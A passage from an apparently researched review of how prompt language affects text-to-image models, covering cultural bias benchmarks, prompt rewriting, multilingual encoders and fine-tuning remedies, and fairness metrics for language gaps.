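Other results had nothing to do with culture. For Arabic, Amharic and several Asian languages, descriptions of Kandinsky 3's images often contained words like "butterflies" and "dreamlike". Descriptions of almost a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's images from Chinese prompts mentioned blood. These pictures resemble the default images that Midjourney produced from unfamiliar words. They count as following the language because they look like other images from the same language, but the model probably could not interpret the prompt. A negative score can therefore mean either that the model imported the culture associated with a language or that it missed the content altogether.

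The effect grew stronger as the prompt passed through the text encoder. Images generated from intermediate layers of two models' encoders had scores only slightly below zero for the early layers and clearly negative scores for the later ones. In Kandinsky 3, the scores for European languages moved back towards zero from layer 20 onwards, while those for most Asian languages kept falling. This suggests that the last layers recover the meaning only in languages the encoder handles well.

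The prompt language influenced images of women more than images of men in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, while the reverse was true in Russian, Turkish and Finnish. The influence of language is not limited to images of people, since scores for prompts about houses correlated at 0.88 with those for prompts about people.

### Images without a recognisable culture

Shi and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem. They expected a Turkish prompt for a traditional building to produce a Turkish-looking building, but it often didn't. Their benchmark, CultureBench, contains 7,932 real images from 15 language regions. Each image has one caption that names only the object and another that adds a cultural modifier, as in "an Italian architecture". Two vision-language models classified the images generated from the translated captions by region, choosing from a list of 15 or "unrecognisable".

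| Model | Correct region with plain prompts |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 9.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.8% |
| Show-o2 | 16.4% |
| PEA-Diffusion | 21.7% |
| AltDiffusion | 23.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 25.1% |

With cultural modifiers in the prompt, AltDiffusion rose to 44% and PEA-Diffusion to 36%, whereas random guessing among the 16 options would be right about 6% of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have learned what Italian or Thai things look like, but that a plain prompt does not activate this knowledge strongly enough.

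The researchers then searched for where the text encoder represents culture. In each layer, they compared the attention between modifiers and nouns for the two kinds of prompt. The difference peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion. To isolate the signals in that layer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activity down into many units, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each unit by multiplying how often it was active by how strongly, and kept those that responded to modifiers but not to plain nouns. Only a few units stood out for each culture.

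Switching off these units in PEA-Diffusion cut the score for prompts with modifiers from 35.6% to 7.7%. Switching off the same number of random units left it at 33.0%. The fix works in the opposite direction, by multiplying the activity z of the selected units:

z_new = (1 + λ) z.

Amplification with λ = 6 raised the score for plain prompts from 21.7% to 33.9% without any training. Training a small extra module in the same layer raised it to 36.6%. On 100 captions from outside the benchmark, amplification raised the score from 15% to 22%, and the trained module raised it to 35%.

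The switching-off test is good evidence that the units carry cultural information, but weaker evidence about why plain prompts fail, especially in models with little multilingual training. Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest culture score and ImageReward, so many of its images probably got the object wrong as well as the region. Some prompts, such as "Silver milk jug", leave little room for regional style. The list of regions has no English-speaking one, so the culture score can't distinguish an image that looks American from one with no recognizable regional style. The claim that the images lean towards English-speaking cultures therefore rests on examples rather than on this score.

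### Values that hardly move

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (November 2026) examines how people in an image treat each other. Its benchmark, VisionValueBench, describes situations that people could handle in different ways, such as a family setting rules for their home. An image might show a father dictating the rules or parents and children writing them together. The situations cover the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, including power distance (how far people accept unequal authority), individualism and indulgence.

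For each dimension, three AI models looked for visible evidence of either side. If A and B are the numbers of images that support only one side and C is the number that support both, the score is

S = (A − B) / (A + B + C).

The study tested 960 situations on six systems, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2-dev. A system's power distance score would be (15 − 70)/100 = −0.55 if 15 images showed only acceptance of unequal authority, 70 showed only equality and 15 showed both. All six systems favoured equality, scoring from −0.60 to −0.79, and all favoured enjoyment over restraint.

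Switching from English to Chinese changed the average score in each dimension by at most 0.09 and never reversed a system's preference. Hindi and Thai had similarly small effects on the three commercial systems. The researchers left the open models out of that comparison because they followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably. Naming a country had a larger effect. With English prompts, setting the scene in China instead of the United States raised power distance by 0.31 and lowered individualism by 0.22. In one example, the American version showed a guest chatting with a host, while the Chinese version showed the guest bowing slightly and offering a gift with both hands. Most preferences still kept their direction.

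The automatic judgments are reasonably reliable but incomplete. On 60 images that people also reviewed, the automatic and human judgments agreed in 84% of cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.65, about as high as the reviewers' agreement with each other. But the AI models detected only about two thirds of the orientations that people found, so they could have missed subtle differences between languages.

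Automatic prompt rewriting can change the values shown in an image more than the prompt language does. One prompt described someone following through on a choice between a family celebration and an enjoyable personal plan. HiDream's rewriting model turned it into a person with outstretched arms on a mountain summit, with no family. The image supported only collectivism without the rewriting and only individualism with it.

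### Whether the findings conflict

The three studies of culture differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Culture named in the prompt | What it measures | Age of the models | Influence of the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoS* | Always | Visual similarity | 2022–2024 | Often stronger than the named identity |
| Shi and colleagues | Not in the main test | Recognisable regional features | 2023–2025 | Usually too weak to identify the region |
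| *Whose Values Are Generated?* | None, or a country | Social values | 2025–2026 | Very small |

The first two results agree on the models they share, though they seem contradictory. Stable Diffusion XL followed the language most in *SoS* and had the lowest score for regional features on CultureBench. AltDiffusion followed the named identity best and came second on CultureBench. A model that can't interpret Finnish can respond to a Finnish prompt for something German with a dreamlike scene that is typical of its Finnish output but neither German nor recognisably Finnish. That kind of image can fail both tests. Better language support helps with both problems.

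Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 don't fit this explanation as well. Version 3 leaned strongly towards the prompt language in *SoS*, and version 3.5 had the best score on CultureBench. We would expect both results if the language itself adds cultural features, which is a fault when the prompt names another culture and an advantage when it names none. However, this is only suggestive because the two studies used different versions.

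The small effect on values may not conflict with *SoS*, because clothes and furniture could change with the language while the relations between people stay the same. But the example images in *Whose Values Are Generated?* were also very similar in composition and content in English and Chinese, which suggests that visible features now change less too. Newer systems handle Chinese better, and some translate prompts into English before generating the image. Running the *SoS* prompts on GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 would show how much the effect has shrunk, but no published study has done so.

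Newer systems still produce cultural stereotypes. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* tested DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5 with 280 everyday prompts, each naming a country and written in a language spoken there. When the systems rewrote the prompts for Finland, they kept mentioning snow, pine and birch, even when the subject was advertising or politics. For Switzerland, words such as "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in most of the rewritten prompts, whether the user had written in German, French or Italian. The country's name must therefore account for much of the effect.

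Rewriting the prompts causes part of the stereotyping. The researchers gave the original and rewritten English prompts to two open models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. Kangaroos and the outback were typical of the images of Australia only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the models added some markers, such as bindis and curry, even with the original prompts.

### When a difference is a fault

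If a prompt names a culture and the model shows a different one because of the prompt's language, that is an error. A Finnish prompt for a German person, for example, should produce a German person. The same applies when the content implies a setting. *SoS* contrasts a medieval knight, who should look the same in any language, with the house of the president, where the user's language may be a sensible clue to which president they mean.

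Open prompts are more difficult because no picture of a family breakfast is culturally neutral. In the rewriting study, prompts set in the United States stayed closest to prompts that named no country, so an English prompt without a location also tends towards a particular place. Someone writing in Korean could reasonably object to getting an American kitchen by default.

A prompt's language is a poor guide to place when people speak it in many countries. CultureBench pairs French with parts of Africa, so a model adjusted to match that pairing could give a user in Paris or Montreal the wrong setting. Similarly, an Arabic prompt could come from Morocco or Saudi Arabia. Finnish and Korean are better clues because their speakers mostly live in one region, but even then the user may be an immigrant or writing about somewhere else.

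Shi and colleagues require cultural cues to suit the context and to appear roughly as often as they do in the real world. Snow, for example, suits some pictures of Finland but is a fault in an advertisement for a beach holiday. Checking how often a cue appears requires many images per prompt, as in MAGBIG, and a decision about which frequencies to aim for.

MAGBIG's target is an equal number of men and women in every occupation. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the actual shares in a particular country could be used instead. German speakers use "Doktor" for doctors in general as well as for men, so under either standard a model can reasonably show a man in one image, but not in all of a hundred images.

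People disagree about what the values shown in images should be compared with. Survey-based country scores put China at 80 out of 100 for power distance and the United States at 40, so a system that followed them would show more deference in images for Chinese users. But those scores are national averages, and many Chinese parents discuss the house rules with their children. Showing a range of families would be fairer to Chinese parents than a national stereotype or the near-uniform equality that the six systems now produce.

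## Ways to narrow the gap: translation, multilingual encoders and fine-tuning

A generator trained on English captions can follow a Finnish prompt if translation software first puts the prompt into English, or if a multilingual text encoder inside the generator converts it into a representation the generator already handles. Developers can also train the generator itself on more languages, using new captions or translated prompts.

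### Translating the prompt into English

Translation leaves the generator unchanged and requires no training. Xing and colleagues tested it on captions that people had written separately in eleven languages. With the original captions as prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average CLIP score of 28.1. Google Translate raised the average to 36.7, not far below the 39.6 for English captions. On PixArt-α the average rose from 29.0 to 39.8, slightly above the English score of 39.0. (Because the captions differ between languages, this doesn't mean that PixArt-α handled the other languages better than English.)

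The choice of translator affects the scores. With NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, the averages were 36.2 and 38.3. The gap between the translators was widest in Arabic, where PixArt-α scored 39.0 with Google Translate and 35.6 with NLLB.

Ambiguous prompts cause some translation errors. The Finnish "kuusi palaa" can mean "the spruce is on fire" or "six pieces". A translator has to pick one meaning, and the generator receives only that one. English can also require a detail that the user left out. The Finnish pronoun "hän" covers both "he" and "she", so the translated version of a prompt about a doctor may specify a man.

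A correct translation can still lose nuance. Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025), who developed the multilingual generator NeoBabel, give the example of Dutch "gezellig", which combines cosiness, conviviality and belonging. If the translator turns a "gezellig" café into a "cosy" one, the generator may draw an empty room with cushions and a fireplace, while a Dutch reader would expect people enjoying each other's company. A language model that rewrites the prompt could add those people, but it could also add things nobody asked for, such as the snow and birches that rewriting models repeatedly added to prompts about Finland.

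### What commercial services document

Google's Imagen image generators support only English natively, according to Google Cloud's *Set text prompt language*. The service therefore detects the prompt's language and translates Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish into English. It passes prompts in any other language to the model as written and returns no error code. Someone who writes in Finnish or Arabic therefore gets an image but no warning that the model may not have interpreted the prompt correctly.

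Even developers may find it hard to tell how a service handles a prompt's language. A Google Cloud page lists French and German as supported languages but omits both from its language codes for API requests. It also gives the default language setting as automatic detection in one place and English in another.

Language detection can fail too. Adobe's *Prompt triggers a language warning* explains that the image generator Firefly sometimes mistakes short English prompts for an unsupported language, though it warns the user when it does. A single word such as "barn", which is also a Swedish word, gives a detector very little evidence of the prompt's language. The Decoder's *Adobe Firefly offers new features and supports over 100 languages* reports that Firefly accepts prompts in 100 languages, but that number doesn't measure how well the images match the prompts in each language.

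Google's guide for developers moving from Imagen to its newer Nano Banana models is available in Hindi, as Firebase's *Imagen से Gemini Nano Banana मॉडल पर माइग्रेट करना*. The list of languages recommended for these models is a better guide to quality than the number of languages they accept. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana, Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation limitations* recommends English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi "for best performance". For Gemini 3 Pro Image, or Nano Banana Pro, it adds Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. The longer list omits Javanese, Swahili, Finnish and Bengali, although Bengali has more than three times as many native speakers as Italian.

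The newer models also reason about a prompt before they draw. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes a "thinking" stage in which a Gemini 3 model reasons through the request and makes up to two trial images. Developers can't switch this stage off, but they can choose whether the software returns the model's thoughts. If an app showed these thoughts, a user writing in Swahili might spot a misreading of the prompt before trying again.

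Some tools let users check a rewritten prompt before generating the image. In the console described in Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the rewritten prompt appears in a box where the user can edit it. This is a good safeguard for people who can read the language it is written in. But rewriting models often answer in English regardless of the language of the original prompt, so many of the people who most need to check the rewritten prompt may be unable to.

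Prompt rewriting is now used with open models as well as closed services. *Whose Values Are Generated?* notes that commercial systems revise prompts "silently", and it also uses a prompt-expansion tool with the open model FLUX.2-dev. Someone who runs an open model can at least inspect the expanded prompt or turn the tool off.

### Replacing the text encoder

A multilingual encoder avoids a separate translation, but the denoiser must be able to use its vectors. In an early solution, AltDiffusion, the developers gave Stable Diffusion an encoder aligned through translated sentences, then trained both the encoder and the denoiser on billions of multilingual image-text pairs. According to Xing and colleagues, this took 64 GPUs at least 19 days, or 1,216 GPU-days. Results improved mainly in the languages the developers had chosen, and English prompts did worse than before on the CoCo-CroLa benchmark.

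MuLan, which Xing and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, trains only an adapter, a small network with fewer than 20 million parameters that connects the text encoder to the denoiser. The encoder, InternVL-LLaMA, is a language model already aligned with images through multilingual captions. During training, the encoder processes an English caption, and the adapter converts the result into the kind of vectors the denoiser expects. The denoiser then estimates the noise in the picture, and the adapter is adjusted to reduce the error in that estimate.

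The adapter can be trained without Finnish captions, because the encoder already gives a Finnish prompt nearly the same vectors as its English translation. Training on 17 million English pairs took 12 hours on eight GPUs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two days for PixArt-α. Because the denoiser stays the same, users can keep add-ons made for it, such as ControlNet, which lets them set the layout of a picture.

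Xing and colleagues also tested whether any multilingual encoder would work. They attached the same kind of adapter to different encoders and generated images from captions in five non-English languages.

| How the encoder learned to match languages | Encoders | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual text only | LLaMA 2, mT5, XLM-R | Failed |
| Translated sentences | Three versions of XLM-R | 33.2 to 34.7 |
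| Images with captions in many languages | Another version of XLM-R | 36.1 |
| Images with captions in many languages | InternVL-LLaMA | 37.8 |

This is direct evidence that an encoder must produce similar vectors for translations of the same text, and that training on many languages alone is not enough. The comparison between the versions of XLM-R is the fairest, because they share a design and differ in how they were trained. InternVL-LLaMA's lead is harder to interpret because the same model calculated the scores.

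In X2I, Ma and colleagues nevertheless used encoders without a special alignment step. They replaced FLUX.1's text encoders with a language model that also processes images and sound, then trained a connecting network so that the new generator's attention layers gave nearly the same outputs as the original's. Both generators received the same English text, so training needed no images. Training on 100,000 texts took 160 GPU-hours, and performance fell by less than 1%.

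X2I takes vectors from every layer of the language model instead of only the last. This may be why it can work with other languages, since the middle layers may represent meaning more independently of the language than the last layer, which is used to predict the next word. Comparing all-layer and last-layer input on translations of the same prompts would test this explanation.

### MuLan's near-equal scores

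MuLan reports an average CLIP score of 39.57 in English and 39.61 in other languages, using the PixArt-α generator. The individual scores for the eleven other languages average about 39.5, but with either figure the language gap seems to have disappeared.

However, InternVL-LLaMA is both MuLan's text encoder and the model that scored the images. If it misrepresents a Hindi word, MuLan can draw the wrong thing and still score high, because the scorer makes the same mistake. The near-equal scores therefore show that the adapter and denoiser turn the encoder's vectors into matching pictures about equally well in every language, but not that the vectors capture what the captions mean.

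The same problem distorts the comparison with translation. If the translator translates that word correctly, PixArt-α can draw the right thing, but the scorer gives the image a lower score. Xing and colleagues repeated their measurements with two other scorers, LAION's multilingual CLIP and VQAScore with GPT-4o.

| Scorer | MuLan, English | MuLan, 11 other languages | Translation, 11 other languages | MuLan, Hindi | Translation, Hindi |
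|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-LLaMA | 39.6 | 39.5 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 34.7 |
| LAION's multilingual CLIP | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| VQAScore | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

(Both systems use PixArt-α, and Google Translate supplied the translations.)

Scores from LAION's CLIP support the claim of near-equality, but MuLan's VQAScore drops from 0.88 in English to 0.73 in the other languages. Part of the drop may come from the captions, which are not parallel across languages, or from how GPT-4o handles them. PixArt-α with translation falls by a similar amount, from 0.85 to 0.74.

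In Hindi, both CLIP-style models score MuLan higher than translation, but VQAScore puts translation ahead by a wide margin. The CLIP-style models' agreement counts for less because both learned from LAION's captions and may share the same weaknesses in Hindi. A shared weakness would also explain why they rate translation so much lower in Hindi than in most other languages. Hindi speakers would have to look at the images to determine which method is better.

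Averaged over all the languages, MuLan and Google Translate perform about equally under every scorer. This claim is better supported than the claim that the gap disappears, and matching translation is still a good result for a system that needs no translator.

The evidence for less common languages is weaker. MuLan is meant for more than 110 languages, and its lead over AltDiffusion in the less common ones comes from an 85-language test scored by InternVL-LLaMA. The fewer captions InternVL-LLaMA was trained on in a language, the more likely it is to cause errors in both the image and the score.

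### Training on captions in several languages

Derakhshani and colleagues trained NeoBabel on captions in English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian from the start of its image training. They built it on Gemma 2, a multilingual language model with about 2 billion parameters. This one model handles both text and images, so there is no need to connect a separate text encoder to a denoiser.

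NeoBabel represents a picture as tokens rather than as noise. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, a tokeniser for images produces a grid of 16 by 16 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 possible codes. During training, the software hides some of these tokens, and the model predicts them from the prompt and the remaining tokens. If J is the set of hidden positions, t the prompt and i* the partly hidden image, training maximises

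Σ_{j∈J} log p(i_j | t, i*),

the total log-probability of the correct codes. To create a new picture, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

The training set has 124 million image-text pairs but far fewer pictures. It began as 39 million English pairs. About 17 million of those pictures also received captions in the other five languages, which added 85 million pairs. A model called InternVL wrote new, detailed English captions for most of the collection. Filters removed captions that were very short, very long or badly matched to the picture. NLLB translated most of the remaining captions, and one of Google's Gemini models translated a smaller set for the final stages of training.

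Translation errors therefore move from the moment of use to the training data, where a developer can filter them and where an occasional mistake matters less than a consistent one. The translated captions also contain little that is specifically Dutch or Persian. NeoBabel can learn "gezellig" only if the translator chose that word for something in an English caption, so teaching it the full meaning would require native captions.

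Derakhshani and colleagues tested the model on m-GenEval and m-DPG, their human-corrected translations of GenEval and DPG-Bench. NeoBabel averaged 0.75 on m-GenEval. BLIP3-o, a model with 8 billion parameters that builds on a multilingual language model but learned to draw from English captions, averaged 0.64. Both scored 0.83 in English. m-DPG uses longer descriptions:

| Model | English | Chinese | Dutch | French | Hindi | Persian |
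|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus Pro (7 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BLIP3-o (8 billion) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| NeoBabel (2 billion) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

NeoBabel's scores vary much less between languages, and it scores highest in all five languages other than English. It still scores 0.12 lower in Hindi than in English, although Hindi had as many training captions as Chinese, Dutch or French. This may be because Gemma 2 started with weaker Hindi or because the Hindi translations were worse.

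The other models received the prompts untranslated, which makes NeoBabel's advantage look larger than it would be in practice. BLIP3-o scores 0.80 on the English prompts, so it would beat NeoBabel in all five other languages if a translator could preserve most of the prompts' content. NeoBabel would still be more efficient. Derakhshani and colleagues report that it is 2.8 times as fast as a translate-then-generate system and uses 59% less memory. These savings would be smaller for a service that already runs a language model to rewrite every prompt.

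Derakhshani and colleagues argue that multilingual training need not make a model worse in English. NeoBabel's equal score on m-GenEval fits this claim, but its lower score on m-DPG doesn't. NeoBabel is also much smaller than its rivals, so a fair test would train the same model twice on the same pictures, once with multilingual captions and once with English captions only.

They also tested prompts that switch language halfway, as many bilingual people do when they write. One half of each English prompt stayed in English and the other half was translated. The score is the cosine similarity between the resulting image and the image from the fully English prompt:

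| Model | English half first | English half second |
|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| BLIP3-o (8 billion) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeoBabel | 0.82 | 0.81 |

These scores use the EVA-CLIP image encoder. Show-o is a useful baseline because it handles little besides English. When the entire prompt was in another language, its images had a similarity of only 0.47 to those from English prompts, so most of its 0.73 must come from the English half of the prompt. NeoBabel's lead of 0.09 over Show-o is therefore a better indication of its skill with mixed prompts than its score of 0.82 alone. NeoBabel achieved this without training on mixed prompts. Real mixed prompts are often messier, though, such as a Hindi sentence in Latin letters with two or three English nouns.

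### Fine-tuning with translated prompts

The further training of generators in *PaMuk-Bench*, or fine-tuning, requires parallel prompts but no new pictures. For PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 3.5, *PaMuk-Bench* gives the original model an English prompt and the model in training its Hindi translation. Both start from the same noisy image z at the same step s, and training minimises the squared difference between the outputs of their denoisers:

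‖D_new(z, s, Hindi) − D_old(z, s, English)‖².

If the original model steers the noise towards two teddy bears, the new one learns to do the same from the Hindi words. Scale-RAE has a simpler version of this training, which directly compares the vectors the two models pass to the denoiser.

The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained small additions to them, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, at the width of 16 used here, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researchers put the additions only in the text encoder for three of the generators, and in both the text encoder and the denoiser for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

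The gains were large but uneven. The last column gives the share of the original gap between Hindi and English that the training closed.

| Generator | Hindi before | Hindi after | English before | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.75 | 15.16 | 27.07 | 44% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.35 | 18.58 | 27.06 | 57% |
| PixArt-Sigma | 6.22 | 23.20 | 26.25 | 85% |
| Scale-RAE | 11.36 | 24.98 | 26.57 | 90% |

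PixArt-Sigma's result is more surprising than Scale-RAE's because Scale-RAE already had a multilingual encoder. PixArt-Sigma's T5 encoder was trained mostly on English and received the Hindi in Latin letters, yet the model recovered nearly as much. A large encoder can apparently learn a good deal of everyday vocabulary from about 8,000 short prompts.

Both versions of Stable Diffusion rely on CLIP encoders, which may have limited their results. Their training settings also differed from those of PixArt-Sigma and Scale-RAE, which used a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each adjustment) five times higher. The researchers chose each generator's settings by testing them on separate prompts, so a poor choice is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

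Training and test prompts came largely from the same collection of photo captions. A prompt for a bicycle on a beach will probably benefit, since such words are common in that collection. A prompt about a dragon, a wedding custom or a medical diagram may contain words that were missing from the training prompts. Scale-RAE might handle these words because its encoder was trained on far more Hindi text, but PixArt-Sigma would have little relevant training to rely on. The method also reproduces the original model's associations. If the English word "breakfast" produces pancakes, the Hindi word will produce pancakes too after training.

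### Costs, small languages and English

| Remedy | What it needs | Languages covered | Effect on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A translator for every request | Those the translator handles well | None |
| AltDiffusion | At least 1,216 GPU-days and billions of pairs | 18 | Loss on CoCo-CroLa |
| MuLan | 4 to 16 GPU-days and 17 million English pairs | More than 110 claimed, with weak evidence for small ones | −1.0 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, +0.6 on PixArt-α |
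| X2I | About 7 GPU-days and 100,000 English texts | Those of its language model | Loss below 1% |
| NeoBabel | 124 million pairs and 2.2 million training steps | 6 | No matched comparison |
| *PaMuk-Bench* fine-tuning | About 8,000 translated prompts per language | 6 | Not measured |

The low training requirements of MuLan and X2I don't include training the encoder, which is the most demanding part. Leaving it out is reasonable for a developer who can download InternVL-LLaMA for free, but a better adapter can't make up for the encoder developers' neglect of a language. Developers can deliberately add a language to NeoBabel, though each one requires millions of captions and more training.

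To protect English performance after fine-tuning, the software can simply switch off the LoRA additions, which restores the original model. It would then have to detect the language of each prompt and, like Firefly, could misidentify short ones. Scale-RAE's training also used the English prompt in one of every four steps to preserve its performance in English. *PaMuk-Bench* did not test any of the fine-tuned generators on English prompts, so it is unknown whether this worked.

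Even a small language community could manage the human work that fine-tuning requires. *PaMuk-Bench* estimates that reviewers spent 640 hours on 49,505 translations, or about 47 seconds each. At that rate, checking 8,000 prompts in Javanese would take a little over a hundred hours. It could take longer, since the draft translations would probably need more correction than those for French or Italian. How much fine-tuning narrows the gap would also depend on the encoder, since the same number of prompts closed 90% of the Hindi gap on one generator and 44% on another.

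Until someone does that work, a Javanese speaker's best option is probably translation. It can fail badly when the translator lacks data, but people who read both languages can check a translated prompt before they use it, which they can't do with a text encoder's vectors. A service could also combine the methods by sending prompts straight to a multilingual generator and translating only those on which the model's experts disagree.

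## What unequal results mean for fairness

A Javanese speaker who translates a prompt into English may get exactly the picture they wanted, but an English speaker doesn't have to do this extra work. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, classifies this kind of burden as a quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works worse for some social groups than for others.

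### Who bears the cost

The review divides quality-of-service harms into alienation, increased labour and loss of benefit, and a language gap can cause all three. A Finnish speaker who asks for a horse and gets an unrelated portrait may conclude that the tool isn't meant for them. If they know English well, they can spend some time rewriting the prompt in English. Otherwise, they can pay for more attempts, accept a picture that ignores the request, or give up, and so lose most of what the tool offers.

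Many of the review's examples come from speech recognition, where one study found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. People responded by changing how they talked to the device. Switching to English for image prompts is harder, since the language can take years to learn.

Failed attempts cost money on services that charge per image. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a user needs 1/p attempts on average. That is 1.25 images at p = 0.8 and 2.5 at p = 0.4, so a user with the lower success rate pays twice as much for the same result. The real difference can be larger because repeated attempts with one prompt aren't independent. If the encoder has never learned "nallekarhua", the twentieth attempt is hardly more likely to show a teddy bear than the first. Friedrich and colleagues counted the attempts needed to get a visible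 face. Doing the same for images that match the complete prompt would show how much a usable picture costs in each language.

A service can also refuse a request. In the tests for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1.5 produced no image for 1 to 2% of the 8,960 prompts, even after several tries, while Imagen 4 refused none. Political prompts set in non-Western or authoritarian countries were especially likely to fail. But these prompts both named the country and used its language, so the language may not have been the reason.

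Representational harm comes from how a system portrays social groups, such as when prompts in some languages produce gender stereotypes or misplaced cultural markers. In the same tests, the rewritten prompts for Egypt were full of words such as "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", whatever the subject. Such harm can also reach people who never use the generator, for example if Egyptians see the resulting pictures in advertisements or schoolbooks.

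The review also describes allocative harms, in which a system withholds resources or opportunities such as housing and jobs. These are harder to connect with image generators, which rarely make such decisions. A shopkeeper who can't get a usable poster may lose customers, but no one seems to have measured such losses.

### What studies of users have found

The most direct evidence about image generators comes from a Montréal workshop described in *WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025). Fourteen residents designed parks and streets with Stable Diffusion XL, helped by architects and AI specialists. The groups talked mostly in French but typed most of their about 440 prompts in English, because French prompts gave more generic images. Some participants tried repeatedly to describe local features, then settled for simpler English words.

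This was a loss, since the pictures were supposed to help residents express their ideas about public space. However, the study didn't run the same prompts in both languages, so the size of the loss is unknown. The organisers had also encouraged people to speak their preferred language but write their prompts in English. French came closest to English on all four generators in *PaMuk-Bench*, so speakers of Romanian or Hindi would probably have had more reason to switch.

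Most other studies of users concern chatbots. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. English was strongly overrepresented in Asian and African countries, and languages that AI models handled badly were particularly rare. A Mongolian student interviewed for *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) had switched to English because the answers in Mongolian "were not very good". Programming students in *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (2024) said they could express themselves better in their own language but often got more accurate results in English.

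Some people write in English out of habit rather than because of a language gap. Some of the programming students, for example, were used to coding in English. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) found that nearly half of the multilingual writers surveyed used AI only in English, and 60% of those had never tried another language with it. These writers may be avoiding a problem that no longer exists, and a developer who looks only at usage records could mistake their habit for a lack of demand for other languages.

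Usage records also leave out people who have given up or never started. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, included 373 non-users in their survey of 1,906 Italian speakers for this reason. A similar survey about image generators among speakers of languages with large gaps would help show whether poor results drive people away. Researchers have measured the gap far better than the time, money or opportunities people lose because of it.

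### Fairness as a number

Researchers disagree on whether a language gap counts as a fairness issue. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) uses "fairness" for differences between social groups, including speakers of different dialects, and treats support for other languages separately as "multilinguality". A model can therefore do well on the paper's fairness tests and fail on Hindi prompts. In contrast, *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's error across languages.

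Even those who treat the gap as a question of fairness can measure it in several ways. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a formula that covers both equal weight for every language and equal weight for every speaker. If language l has n_l speakers and the technology has the utility u_l in it, the overall utility is

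M = Σ d_l u_l, with d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n_k^τ.

The sum in the second formula runs over all languages k. At τ = 0 every language counts equally, and at τ = 1 each language counts in proportion to its number of speakers. The utility is the performance divided by the best possible performance or, if that is unknown, by the performance in the best-served language.

The CLIP scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *PaMuk-Bench* show how much the choice of τ matters. With the native-speaker counts from the earlier rank correlation, in millions and in the order Hindi, Arabic, French, Italian, Romanian and Danish, the average weighted by speakers is

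(528 × 7.35 + 350 × 6.75 + 80 × 25.08 + 65 × 23.48 + 24 × 18.97 + 6 × 19.37) / 1,053 = 9.8.

The plain average is 16.8, and τ = 0.5 gives 12.9. The table adds Scale-RAE, the generator with a multilingual encoder, for comparison.

| Measure over the six languages | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Scale-RAE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| Average gap to English | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average as a ratio to English | 0.62 | 0.64 |
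| Worst-served language | 6.8 (Arabic) | 11.4 (Hindi) |
| Average weighted by native speakers | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The two generators look almost equally good on the first three measures. Scale-RAE is clearly ahead on the others because it does much better in Hindi and Arabic. But a Danish speaker would get images that match the prompt better from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (19.4 versus 16.5), and none of the measures shows this.

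The average gap of 10.2 points doesn't describe any group's experience very well, because it combines a gap of 2.0 points for French with one of 20.3 for Arabic. The ratio of a language's score to the English score understates the loss, because even unrelated images and captions score above zero. The ratio also rises when a model gets worse in English, even though speakers of other languages gain nothing.

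The score of the worst-served language draws attention to the people with the most to gain. However, it doesn't reflect improvements in other languages, and it depends on which languages the researchers tested. If *PaMuk-Bench* had included a language with even less training data, Arabic might not have come last.

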